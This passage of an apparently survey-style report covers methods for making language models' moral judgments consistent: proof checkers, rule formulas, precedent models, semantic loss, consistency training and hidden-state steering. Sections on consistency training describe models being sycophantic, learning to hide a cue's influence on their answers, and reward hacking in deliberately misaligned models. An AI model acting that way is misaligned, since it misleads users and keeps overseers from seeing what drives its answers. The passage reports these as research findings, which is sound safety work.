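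KD, which gave the most proofs in Farjami and colleagues' tests, is vulnerable to the paradox. Their test cases include two patterns of inference that start from "given A, B is obligatory" and conclude that B is obligatory. One adds the fact that A as a premise, and the other adds the obligation to do A. Each pattern seems reasonable alone, but together they produce the clash about Jones. No category of test case is specifically about broken duties, so KD's high success rate is weak evidence that it would handle apologies and amends correctly.

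### Letting a rule give the verdict

A proof checker leaves the verdict to the language model. *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* (Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine, 2024), a fuller version of a 2023 workshop paper, instead uses GPT-4 only to extract morally relevant features from a story. A separate formula, designed to predict what people would say, turns those features into a judgment.

In one set of stories, a stranger offers Hank money to damage his neighbour's property. The formula, which comes from earlier work in moral psychology, gives the predicted acceptability p:

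p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(offer − β·comp)))

Here "offer" is what the stranger pays, "comp" is what it would cost to undo the damage, and β and γ are constants. For example, with β = 1, γ = 0.01 and an offer of $1,000, p is 0.88 if repairs cost $800 and 0.12 if they cost $1,200.

The same two numbers always give the same p, however the story is worded. The formula also keeps related judgments consistent with each other, because with positive constants a higher repair cost can never make the damage more acceptable. But it can't correct the numbers it receives, so inconsistent estimates can still produce inconsistent judgments. If GPT-4 estimates the repairs at $800 in one version of the story and $1,200 in another, the judgment changes from mostly acceptable to mostly unacceptable.

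Kwon and colleagues tested three versions of the method on MoralExceptQA, 148 stories about breaking rules against damaging property, jumping a queue and cannonballing into a pool. In the first version, GPT-4 chose the features, and a regression fitted to human judgments set their weights. The second used features from psychological studies, and the third also used the formula from those studies where one existed.

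| Method | Accuracy | Average error in predicted acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 84.3% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 chooses features, regression | 83.3% | 0.10 |
| Features from psychology, regression | 84.1% | 0.10 |
| Features and formula from psychology | 84.1% | 0.11 |
| Human readings of the features, formula from psychology | 88.1% | 0.08 |

The hybrids beat the previous best system by about 20 F1 points, but that system used an older language model. They were no better than GPT-4 alone at yes/no verdicts, but much better at predicting how many people would approve, which is useful when opinion is divided.

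Human readings of the features gave the best results, even though people often overestimated repair costs and GPT-4's estimates were close to the true costs. A system may therefore need to reproduce human misreadings to predict human judgment, but presumably should not reproduce them if it is meant to judge well. The test does not distinguish between these two aims.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the hybrids' verdicts vary less with wording than GPT-4's own. Kwon and colleagues averaged GPT-4's verdicts over four wordings of the prompt, but reported a single set of predictions for each hybrid. To test the hybrids' consistency, they would have had to reword the stories and extract the features again.

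### Joining conditions with explicit connectives

Many rules cannot be reduced to numbers like a price and a repair cost. Logitext, which Oh, Stern and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, designed for documents such as content policies, keeps the conditions in ordinary language and formalizes only the words that connect them. In their main example, a message is disruptive if it addresses a group (C₁), the group is defined by something like ethnicity or nationality (C₂), and the message contains bias (C₃), violence (C₄) or genocide (C₅):

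disruptive = C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ (C₃ ∨ C₄ ∨ C₅)

The symbols ∧ and ∨ mean "and" and "or". A language model classifies each condition as true or false, and a solver computes the verdict. For "Americans love ice cream", C₁ and C₂ are true, and C₄ and C₅ are clearly false. The verdict then depends on C₃, which covers stereotyping. If the model detects a stereotype in one version of the sentence but not in another, the solver will return two different verdicts.

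The solver can also list every combination of conditions that would make a message disruptive. GPT-5 missed more than 99% of these combinations on the team's policies. With a complete list, someone writing moral rules could find unintended verdicts before any real case comes up.

Oh and colleagues tested Logitext on moderation, legal and general instruction tasks, not on moral judgments. In their expanded tests, Logitext was more accurate than prompting a model with a few examples on seven of ten legal and instruction tasks. It did much worse on the other three, scoring 33% against 72% on one legal task, so its average over all ten was slightly lower, at about 62% against 64%. In their earlier tests on legal tasks, they traced errors to two causes. Sometimes the model misread a condition, though it reached the right answer when it considered the whole text at once. In other cases, the person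 marking up the text had treated a list of examples as a list of requirements.

How much a misread condition affects the verdict depends on whether the rule joins its conditions with "and" or "or". Suppose five conditions are all true, and the model reads each correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. If the rule requires all five, the verdict is right only 77% of the time. If it requires any one of them, the verdict is wrong only when the model misreads all five, which almost never happens. Oh and colleagues found that "or" gave this protection in an extended version of their example policy. Most messages had at least one misread condition, but many of those conditions were alternatives in an "or" list, where a single mistake need not change the verdict.

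They also ran each message through that policy 100 times. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, usually read a given condition either correctly or incorrectly every time, and it misread the condition about gender across many messages. Such repeated errors are better for consistency than random ones, and a developer could try to fix them by rewording the condition. But repeating identical messages does not show how rewording them would change the readings.

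### Past cases as constraints

Formulas and policies require someone to write the rules in advance. Courts in common-law countries develop rules case by case, and later decisions have to respect earlier ones. The philosopher John Horty's reason model of precedent makes this requirement precise. *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (Canavotto, 2022) sets out the model's definitions.

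A case consists of factors, each favouring one side, together with a decision and the reason for it. The reason is a set of factors that favour the winning side. The decision shows that this reason outweighs all the opposing factors in the case. A new decision is allowed only if it does not reverse any priority that earlier decisions set.

Suppose a model judges two cases in which Sam breaks a promise to help a friend move house.

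| | Against Sam | For Sam | Judgment | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | broke a promise | took an injured stranger to hospital | acceptable | the stranger was injured |
| Case 2 | broke a promise; the friend had no other help | took an injured stranger to hospital | wrong | Sam broke a promise |

The injured stranger outweighs the promise in case 1 but not in case 2, so the two decisions are inconsistent. But the model could consistently condemn Sam in case 2 if its reason were that he broke a promise and the friend had no other help. Only the promise weighed against the stranger in case 1, so that decision didn't establish that the stranger outweighs both factors together. Lawyers call this distinguishing a precedent, and it allows exceptions that a naive entailment check would flag as contradictions.

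Horty's simpler result model does not use the stated reasons. As *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes it, a precedent controls a new case only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won the precedent. Case 2 has an extra factor against Sam, so the result model would allow either verdict on it. The result model would suit a neural model that outputs only verdicts, but it would catch fewer conflicts.

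The original rule requires the stored cases to be consistent from the start, which collections of human judgments rarely are. Canavotto therefore studies a version, suggested by Horty, in which a new decision only has to avoid adding inconsistencies. She proves that at least one decision is then always allowed and that the precedents never require both verdicts on the same case. The check is also fast. With ten factors on each side, there are about a million pairs of opposing reasons, but her method needs at most 2,000 comparisons for 1,000 stored cases.

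The order of cases can decide the outcome. If Case 2 came first, with the same verdict and reason, the model would have to condemn Sam in Case 1 as well. In law, arguments for binding later courts in this way include predictability and the authority of the court that decided first. A language model's first answer has no comparable authority, so developers would need some other reason to treat it as binding, such as human review.

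The model also assumes that a factor always favours the same side, which many philosophers deny about morality. Someone's enjoyment of an activity usually counts in its favour, but enjoying another person's humiliation makes the activity worse. A program could treat these two kinds of enjoyment as separate factors, but someone would have to anticipate the difference.

### Precedent in machine ethics

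Canavotto and Horty proposed using precedent for machine ethics in a 2022 conference paper. The abstract of Canavotto's later University of Maryland talk, *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (2023), describes how a body of norms could grow from separate decisions made by different people in particular circumstances. It suggests a robot childminder as a possible application and mentions no experiment with a neural network.

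Thoelke (2024), in *Towards a generalized Reason model*, argues that the reason model could combine the clarity of hand-written rules with the scalability of machine learning. The Vienna research fund WWTF lists a project by Agata Ciabattoni, Horty and Cristinel Mateis that aims to automatically translate large sets of norms, such as traffic regulations, and to derive complex norms from simple decisions. Canavotto notes that other researchers use versions of Horty's models to analyse how machine-learning systems base decisions on their training data. This is different from holding a learned ethics model to its own past judgments, which no published work appears to have tested.

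The closest working system learns from past cases without a neural network. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) give each moral reason a numerical weight. In the simplest version, an act is obligatory if the reasons for it outweigh the reasons against, forbidden if they weigh less, and optional if the two sides balance. A genetic algorithm searches for weights that reproduce the known verdicts by repeatedly varying candidate sets of weights and keeping the best. Extra considerations can strengthen, weaken or cancel a reason, which partly answers the objection about enjoyment.

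A conference abstract also titled *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024) reports at least 95% accuracy under reasonable conditions, and at least 80% when the training data covers only a small share of the possible cases. The method also tolerates inconsistent training cases because it looks for the best overall fit. But it takes each case as a list of reasons, so it would need a language model to identify the reasons in a story written in ordinary language.

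### Errors in translation

Proof checkers, symbolic rules and precedent models can guarantee a result only for the formulas or features they receive. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists common errors in translating sentences into logic. A translator may drop a "not", confuse "all" with "some", replace "if" with "and", or reverse a conditional, so that "if you lied, you owe an apology" becomes "if you owe an apology, you lied". When translating several sentences together, it may also invent a premise or leave one out.

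Some sentences have no single correct translation. "All secrets should not be shared" can mean that no secret should be shared or that some should not be. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) cites human audits of translated text in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading. A checker that compares two judgments may therefore find a contradiction under one reading and none under another.

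Clark and Katz use a hand-built grammar of English to derive the possible readings of a sentence, and a solver to check whether a language model's translation of the sentence into logic is equivalent to one of them. In tests on tens of thousands of translations, the method's verdicts were almost always right, though it gives no verdict when it cannot interpret a sentence or complete its search. Models corrected only 4.8% of the faulty translations without feedback and 22.8% with it. The rate reached 62.6% when the feedback included the closest correct reading, but that nearly gives the model the answer. The tests used factual and logical sentences, and the method's target logic has no operators for obligation or permission, so the method would need to be extended before it could check translations into deontic logic.

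In *PolicyKG* (2026), the language model Mistral 7B assigned the correct deontic type, such as obligation or permission, to 86.9% of 443 institutional rules. A simple classifier based on word counts and six markers of obligation or permission did better, at 90.3%, though it had been trained on labelled rules from the same collection. Error rates could be higher for everyday moral statements such as "I'd tell her if I were you", which often lack the explicit words, like "must" and "may", that written policies usually contain.

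Few studies directly measure how accurately models translate moral text into formulas. Farjami and colleagues report syntax errors in 2% to 19% of cases, but these are the least dangerous kind because the prover rejects malformed formulas. It accepts well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning, and Farjami and colleagues don't report how often those occur. The nearest figure comes from the Reddit system described earlier, where human reviewers judged 81% of GPT-5.1's analyses of comments correct.

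Repeated revision can make undetected errors more likely to survive. Logic-Explainer and the logic-parametric system both stop once they have a proof that meets their criteria. They try again when a mistranslation blocks the proof, but not when one happens to make it work, so errors that favour the conclusion will be overrepresented among successful proofs. People could measure how serious the problem is by taking a sample of these proofs and comparing each formula with the original sentence.

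Imperfect translation into logic can still be worthwhile when the source text is explicit. *DeonticBench* (2026) cites a study from the same year in which combining language models with Prolog solvers improved reasoning about statutes. Statutes usually spell out their conditions and exceptions, so translating them requires less guesswork than translating a story about a broken promise.

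## Training a model to satisfy logical constraints

Solvers, proof checkers and explicit rules correct a model's answers from outside, so they must run again for every new question. Training changes the network itself, so its answers may agree with one another more often even without these tools. Developers can add logically related examples to the training data or build the constraint into the loss function. A related method, consistency training, teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains an irrelevant hint.

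### Learning from related examples

As described earlier, Delphi learns to accept each rule of thumb in its yes/no data and to reject its negation. For each pair, training minimizes −log P(accept the original) − log P(reject the negation). This loss approaches zero only if Delphi gets both statements right, which makes its answers consistent. But for many pairs the loss is still not close to zero when training ends, and it has no terms for statements outside the data. Delphi learns to tend to give opposite answers to a new statement and its negation, but it is not guaranteed to do so. If later training with new labels reversed its verdict on the original statement, the method would not ensure that its verdict on the negation changed too.

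Jiang and colleagues also used targeted examples to reduce Delphi's errors. They took 78,131 queries from its public demonstration, most about gender, race or another social identity, and had at least three people check each answer. This produced 200,000 question-and-answer pairs, which they added to the Norm Bank to train a new version, Delphi+. On the 8,094 human-rights statements described earlier, errors fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, or from about 105 statements to 57. When the statements said that people "should have" a right instead of "have" it, errors fell from 0.2% to 0.1%.

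A single rule could cover all these statements, but Delphi+ had to learn it from examples, and it still denied some groups a right. The test does not include the general rule, so it measures agreement with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights rather than contradictions among Delphi's own answers. Some of the errors may not be moral ones, because "Homeless people have the right to own property" can be read as a description of how the world treats homeless people. That would explain why adding "should" removes most of the errors.

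### A loss for broken constraints

Training works by adjusting a network's parameters to reduce a number called the loss. In 2018, Xu and colleagues introduced semantic loss, which measures how likely a model is to break a constraint:

loss = −log P(constraint holds)

To calculate the probability that a model's judgments satisfy a constraint, a program lists every combination of true and false that the constraint allows, multiplies the model's probabilities within each combination, and adds the products. The multiplication treats the judgments as independent.

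Suppose a model gives "trespassing is always wrong" (A) a probability of 0.9 and "trespassing to put out a fire is wrong" (B) a probability of 0.2. A implies B, so the constraint forbids only the combination in which A is true and B is false.

| A | B | Probability | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | yes |
| true | false | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | no |
| false | true | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | yes |
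| false | false | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | yes |

The three allowed rows add up to 0.28, and the loss is −log 0.28 = 1.27, using natural logarithms.

Exactly one of a statement and its negation must be true. If the model assigns probability 0.8 to "it is okay to skip a cousin's wedding" and 0.6 to "it is not okay to skip a cousin's wedding", the constraint holds with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44, and the loss is 0.82. This constraint would be wrong for "you must go" and "you must not go", which are contraries and can both be false. For such pairs, the constraint should only forbid accepting both. With the same two probabilities, it holds with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52, and the loss is 0.65. Using the stricter constraint on contraries would train the model to treat every optional act as either required or forbidden.

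The number of combinations doubles with each added statement, so 30 statements give more than a billion. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) avoid listing them all by compiling each constraint into a circuit, a compact network of additions and multiplications that gives the same total. For "A implies B", a circuit can compute (1 − P(A)) + P(A) × P(B) = 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28, with two terms instead of three. Compiling one formula and computing its loss took 2.5 milliseconds.

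At each training step, the program queries the model on every statement in a constraint and feeds the probability of an answer such as "true" into the circuit. Since the circuit contains only sums and products, the program can differentiate the loss to find which way to adjust each parameter to reduce it. This is hard to do with a MaxSAT solver, because small changes in its inputs either leave the solution unchanged or change it abruptly.

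### Which judgment gives way

The trespassing model can reduce its loss in two ways. It can give up the absolute rule by lowering A from 0.9 to 0.2, which reduces the loss from 1.27 to 0.17. Or it can condemn the person who climbs a fence to put out a fire by raising B from 0.2 to 0.9, which reduces the loss to 0.09. Most people would prefer to give up the rule, but either change satisfies the constraint.

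Training still favours one of them. A network computes a raw score for each answer and converts it to a probability with an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat close to 0 and 1. The loss initially pushes B's score up with strength 0.51 and A's down with strength 0.26. The ratio of these strengths is P(B)/(1 − P(A)), or 0.2/0.1, so the judgment the model is less sure of gets the stronger push. The final result also depends on how the two judgments share parameters, but training tends to change a less confident correct answer more than a confident mistake.

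Calanzone and colleagues use facts from a database to settle the direction. If the database lists A as true, the constraint becomes "A is true, and A implies B", which allows only the first row of the table. The loss is then −log 0.18 = 1.71, and it falls only if the probability of A or B rises. This works well for "an albatross is a bird", which a reference book can confirm. For trespassing, someone has to decide whether the rule has no exceptions, and training then applies that decision to every case the rule covers.

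Semantic loss also rewards certainty. A model that gives "okay" and "not okay" a probability of 0.5 each is coherent, since the two add up to 1. But the loss is calculated as if the answers were independent, which makes the probability that exactly one is true only 0.5 and the loss 0.69. The loss reaches zero only when the model is certain of one answer. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence can bias what a model learns. On a moral question that divides people about equally, it would bias the model towards a firm verdict.

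### Tests on factual questions

Calanzone and colleagues tested their models only on factual statements. For the main tests they used BeliefBank, the collection of facts and rules about animals and plants described earlier. They first trained a version of Macaw with 770 million parameters on facts about seven kinds of animal or plant, then tested it on 12,636 facts covering 85 kinds. Some versions were trained only on facts that could serve as premises of the rules, so these versions had to infer many of the conclusions.

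| Method | Accuracy (F1) | Implications satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 81 | 83% |
| ConCoRD's solver, no further training | 91 | 91% |
| Ordinary training, premises only | 3 | 72% |
| Semantic loss, premises and rules | 96 | 99% |
| Ordinary training, 75% of all facts | 97 | 98% |
| Semantic loss, 75% of all facts and rules | 95 | 98% |

The model trained with semantic loss beat the solver, which runs when the model answers, and also answered faster. The comparison with ordinary training on the premises is less fair. About 90% of the facts were false, and the model with ordinary training learned to call almost everything false. The model trained with semantic loss was also given the rules, from which many of the missing answers follow. A stronger baseline would first use the rules to derive those answers, then train on them in the ordinary way.

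Ordinary training did as well as semantic loss when three quarters of the facts were available. The method therefore helps most when reliable rules are plentiful and labelled cases are scarce. But in everyday morality, labelled judgments are plentiful, as in the Norm Bank, and few rules hold without exception.

A second set of tests used Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and trained it on different constraints.

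| Llama 2 model and method | Accuracy (F1) | Implications satisfied | Opposite answers to a statement and its negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no further training | 27 | 45% | 34% |
| 7B, prompted to reason step by step | 52 | 64% | 40% |
| 70B, no further training | 47 | 31% | 13% |
| 7B, ordinary training on facts | 21 | 76% | 10% |
| 7B, negation constraint | 22 | 14% | 48% |
| 7B, implication constraint | 98 | 99% | 1% |
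| 7B, both constraints | 75 | 76% | 82% |

Training on one constraint damaged the other. The model trained on implications was almost perfect on facts and implications, but it gave a statement and its negation the same answer 99% of the time. Testing only implications would not have revealed this problem. Training on both constraints gave the best overall balance, but accuracy was well below 98%, and the model still contradicted itself on 18% of negation pairs. Its perplexity, a measure of error in predicting ordinary text, also rose from 52 to 62.

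The improvement carried over to some new facts. In another experiment, the team trained Llama 2 7B on six general categories, such as dog and car, and tested it on 432 narrower kinds. F1 rose from 21 to 72, and the share of implications satisfied rose from 63% to 80%. But performance on reversed implications, such as "if it is not an animal, it is not a dog", fell from 84% to 59%.

The models trained on BeliefBank's implications also did better on EntailmentBank, a set of 302 multi-step arguments. This is weaker evidence because every statement in those arguments is true, so a model that accepted everything would get a perfect score. The implication-trained model had already accepted many statements along with their negations.

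None of this training guarantees that a model won't contradict itself. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) contrasts semantic loss, which only penalizes violations during training, with methods that build the constraint into the prediction step. In one set of its tests, semantic loss changed average F1 by no more than 0.02, though it gained 0.11 to 0.15 on sudoku, where the constraints are tight. Building a constraint into prediction is easiest when a network outputs all the linked values together, as in a sudoku grid, but a chatbot usually gives its moral judgments one at a time, in separate conversations.

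### The nearest moral applications

No published study appears to have trained a learned ethics model with semantic loss. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) adapts the method to models that write text word by word, and uses it to make their output less toxic. Reducing toxicity does not make a model's verdicts agree with each other. The paper also warns that the same loss could make a model more toxic, because it works with any constraint.

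*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) uses Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), an algorithm that has a language model label its own training data. ICM starts with a few randomly labeled examples, then repeatedly labels a new example or changes an old label. It scores the whole set by how well the model can predict each label from the others, minus a penalty for logical contradictions, and usually keeps only changes that raise the score. Developers can then train the model on the finished labels.

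On 2,024 yes/no statements from the Norm Bank, ICM's labels matched human labels at least 81% of the time for each of four models. Training on these labels worked about as well as training on human labels. Results on the ETHICS dataset varied by framework. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on common-sense morality but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons. On the human-rights statements, ICM's labels were wrong in 4.1% of cases, compared with 12.0% for the four models without it and 9.9% for their chatbot versions. Delphi had a lower error rate, 1.3%, but it had learned from the Norm Bank's human judgments.

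Logical consistency probably contributed little to the Norm Bank result. If Alizadeh and colleagues drew their sample at random from the 478,000 yes/no statements, it would contain only about four pairs of a statement and its negation. The gain must then come mainly from choosing labels that predict one another. Choosing labels this way favours any pattern that runs through the data, so a widespread prejudice could score as well as a sound principle. The study reports accuracy but not how often the trained models contradict themselves. The datasets were also public before the models were released, so memorized answers could account for some of the accuracy.

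### Training a model to ignore a cue

Consistency training instead aims to keep a model's answer the same whether or not the prompt includes a cue such as the user's opinion. Language models often show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. For example, a model might answer an exam question correctly, then switch to the wrong answer B when the user adds "I think it's B". *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a model to prevent such changes.

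Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), an earlier method, works on outputs. The model answers a clean prompt, the developer adds a cue to the prompt, and further training makes the model give its original answer to the cued version. Activation consistency training (ACT) works on hidden states, the vectors of numbers that a network computes for a piece of text at each layer. It minimizes the squared distance between the hidden states for the cued prompt and those that the original model computed for the clean one, averaged over the layers and over the text that ends both prompts. (Developers can also shift hidden states while a model runs, without any training.)

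On five Google models, both methods reduced sycophancy by about the same amount and had little effect on accuracy when no cue was present. In the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, ACT raised the share of sycophancy-free answers from 49% to 64%. Copying the clean hidden states into the network raised it to 86%, so training achieved less than half of that improvement. The questions came from MMLU, a set of mostly factual exam questions.

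This training teaches the model to give the same answer when a cue is added to the prompt. It never compares judgments with different content, so it does not address logical consistency. It also relies on the model's answer to the prompt without the cue. If that answer is wrong, the model learns to repeat the mistake more reliably.

In a later training method, from *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its own answer to the cued prompt, and a frozen copy given only the clean prompt scores each word. Averaged over three models, sycophantic answers fell from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for BCT. The method also largely avoided side effects such as a 28-point drop on a mathematics test.

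A model can also learn to hide a cue's influence. BCT trains it to reproduce an entire answer that never mentions the cue, and Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that BCT-trained models mentioned the cue less often even when it had changed their answer. Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives rewards, to match only the rate of a chosen behaviour. If T is 1 when an answer follows the cue and 0 when it does not, the reward is

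−(p − p₀)(T − p)

where p is the share of answers that follow the cue and p₀ is the share that give the same answer without it. For example, if p is 0.40 and p₀ is 0.05, following the cue earns −0.21 and ignoring it earns +0.14. The reward doesn't depend on the explanation, so the model remains free to mention the cue. On types of cue that the training had not included, this method reduced cue-following at least as much as BCT and did not significantly reduce how often the models mentioned the cue. For moral advice, that openness would let a user see that their own opinion had influenced the verdict.

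### Consistent in the wrong direction

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven methods on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. BCT and ACT cut reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task) by 49 and 55 percentage points, but increased sycophancy by 10 and 19 points. These models were already sycophantic before consistency training, so their own answers were poor examples to copy. Across the methods in which a model generates its own training labels, sycophancy rose by about 20 points in a version of Llama without chatbot training and by close to zero in the chatbot version. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that a different kind of training, reinforcement learning on moral arguments, also made verdicts steadier but no more accurate.

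Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, trained the language model Qwen3-14B to treat matched topics from the left and right alike, such as socialism and capitalism. They rewarded both balanced tone and helpfulness, because training on tone alone would have encouraged evasive answers to everything. The score for balanced tone rose from 21% to 62%, and the score for helpfulness rose from 52% to 95%. When the model had to choose between outcomes for different groups, its choices also gave more equal weight to people's lives across race, religion and political orientation, although the training did not directly target this effect. Still, treating the matched topics equally can itself be a moral decision, and someone who thinks the evidence favours one side could reject the assumption that they deserve equal treatment.

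In moral questions, the cue may be relevant, like the remark added in the Reddit study that most people thought the narrator had overreacted. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested whether models learn to tell good cues from bad ones. They trained two small models on the same multiple-choice questions with four methods, including BCT, ACT and rate matching. On questions that the models got wrong without a hint, hints towards the right answer lost about as much influence as hints towards a different wrong answer. Using the correct answers to choose BCT's training targets did not fix this, and mostly weakened the training's effect on both kinds of hint.

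The training's effect also depended on where the cue appeared. All the training cues came before the question, and when Gupta and colleagues moved them to the end of the prompt, ACT removed less than a tenth of the harmful cue-following. They then examined a few attention heads, components that move information from one part of a text to another, which were already known to carry cues to the answer. Resetting these heads to their values for the clean prompt corrected between 60% and 91% of the remaining cue-induced errors, about the same share as before training, so the training had weakened the cue but the network still used the same mechanism to carry it.

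## Steering a model's hidden states

Steering changes a model's hidden states while it runs, without changing its parameters. A developer looks for a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to a moral concern, such as loyalty, and adds a vector in that direction whenever the model answers. The effect ends when the developer stops adding the vector. Activation consistency training instead makes a permanent change, adjusting the parameters until the hidden states for two prompts nearly match.

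### Finding a direction

A language model with about 7 billion parameters typically has around 30 layers. At each layer it computes a vector of about 4,000 numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). Researchers usually record the vector at the last token of the prompt, because by then the network has processed the whole text.

The simplest way to find a direction is a difference of means. The researcher collects texts with some property (set A) and texts without it (set B), averages the hidden states of each set, and subtracts:

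v = (mean of h over A) − (mean of h over B)

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers. If the hidden states for cruel acts averaged (3, 1) and those for breaches of etiquette averaged (1, 1), v would be (2, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number. Since v captures every average difference between the two sets, it will partly represent length if the descriptions of cruel acts are also longer.

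A linear probe instead learns the direction from labelled examples. It computes p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state and σ is the S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Training finds the weights w and constant b that best predict the labels, and w then serves as the direction.

A probe can be highly accurate without having found a moral distinction. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) trained a probe to distinguish two ways of asking whether an act is acceptable, one beginning with a rule ("Given the social rule that…") and the other with outcomes ("Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved…"). The probe classified every test question correctly when the wording followed these templates, but it got only 19 of 32 (59%) right when the wording was new, which is not clearly better than guessing. A hand-written keyword detector got 75%. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan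 (2026) had a similar problem in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, where their probes for five ethical frameworks in six models relied partly on surface features of the benchmark's templates.

### Contrast-consistent search

Probes normally need labels, and on moral questions people disagree about the labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe with a logical constraint in place of labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

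1. Turn each yes/no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No".
2. Record the model's hidden state for each text.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
4. Train a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text, by minimizing a loss that uses no correct answers.

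The loss for one question is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term is zero when the probe assigns a probability of zero to at least one of the two texts. The following examples show why the loss needs both terms.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
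| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With only the first term, a probe could answer 0.5 to everything. With only the second, it could reject every text.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, covering areas such as film reviews, news categories, reading comprehension and common sense, but not moral judgments. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. Its accuracy also varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt. When the prompt began with a series of wrong answers, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on that model did not fall.

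The constraint applies to the probe, not the model, so the model's own answers can still contradict each other. The loss also can't determine which end of the direction means "true", because a probe that reversed every answer would do equally well. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. For moral statements, someone would have to decide which end means "right", perhaps by checking a few cases that nearly everyone agrees on.

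### Other features that satisfy the loss

The main objection to CCS is that many features besides truth minimize its loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. If f is 1 when a question has some feature, such as mentioning an animal, and 0 otherwise, a probe can output p⁺ = f and p⁻ = 1 − f. The two probabilities always sum to one, and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero and the probe is perfectly consistent, even though it detects animals rather than truth.

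This proves that such a solution exists but not that training will find it, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. With these words added, the probe told positive reviews from negative ones no better than chance, and in many training runs it perfectly predicted which word was there. In a second test, they replaced the random words with a character's opinion, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The probe then mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's.

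The subtraction in CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, the final "Yes" or "No". But *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS makes similar predictions to principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction in which data vary most and has no consistency term. So the consistency constraint may contribute little to CCS's accuracy.

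This is a serious problem for moral questions because a probe trained on moral statements might detect other prominent features, such as what most people think, what the user thinks, or whether the text mentions violence. A probe that detects any of these could still give a statement and its negation probabilities that sum to one, and researchers can't look up the correct moral answers in a reference book to check whether it has found the right feature.

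### Adding the direction

Once researchers have a direction, they can test whether changing it changes the model's answers. The basic edit is

h' = h + αv

where h is the hidden state at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the opposite way. The later layers then work from h' instead of h, so a single addition can affect the whole answer. Developers usually repeat the edit for every token that the model writes.

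The value of α means little by itself, because hidden states are much longer vectors in some models than in others. In Shi's experiments, α = 60 in one model and α = 2 in another changed the hidden states by about the same proportion. Any large enough change will disturb a model's output, so researchers compare the steering vector's effect with that of random vectors of the same length. Shi's direction for the framing of a question changed the gap between the scores for "acceptable" and "unacceptable" by 1.72 units on average, while two random vectors changed it by 0.78 and 0.64.

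### Steering moral answers

The widest test so far used moral foundations theory from psychology, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, collected about 200 short scenarios and computed a difference of means. They then steered 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters while the models answered a standard moral questionnaire.

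In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the questionnaire score for that foundation rose roughly linearly with steering strength and fell when the sign was reversed. Yu and colleagues chose the layer that responded best to steering for each combination, so the effect would probably be less regular at an arbitrary layer. Moderate steering largely preserved the models' general abilities.

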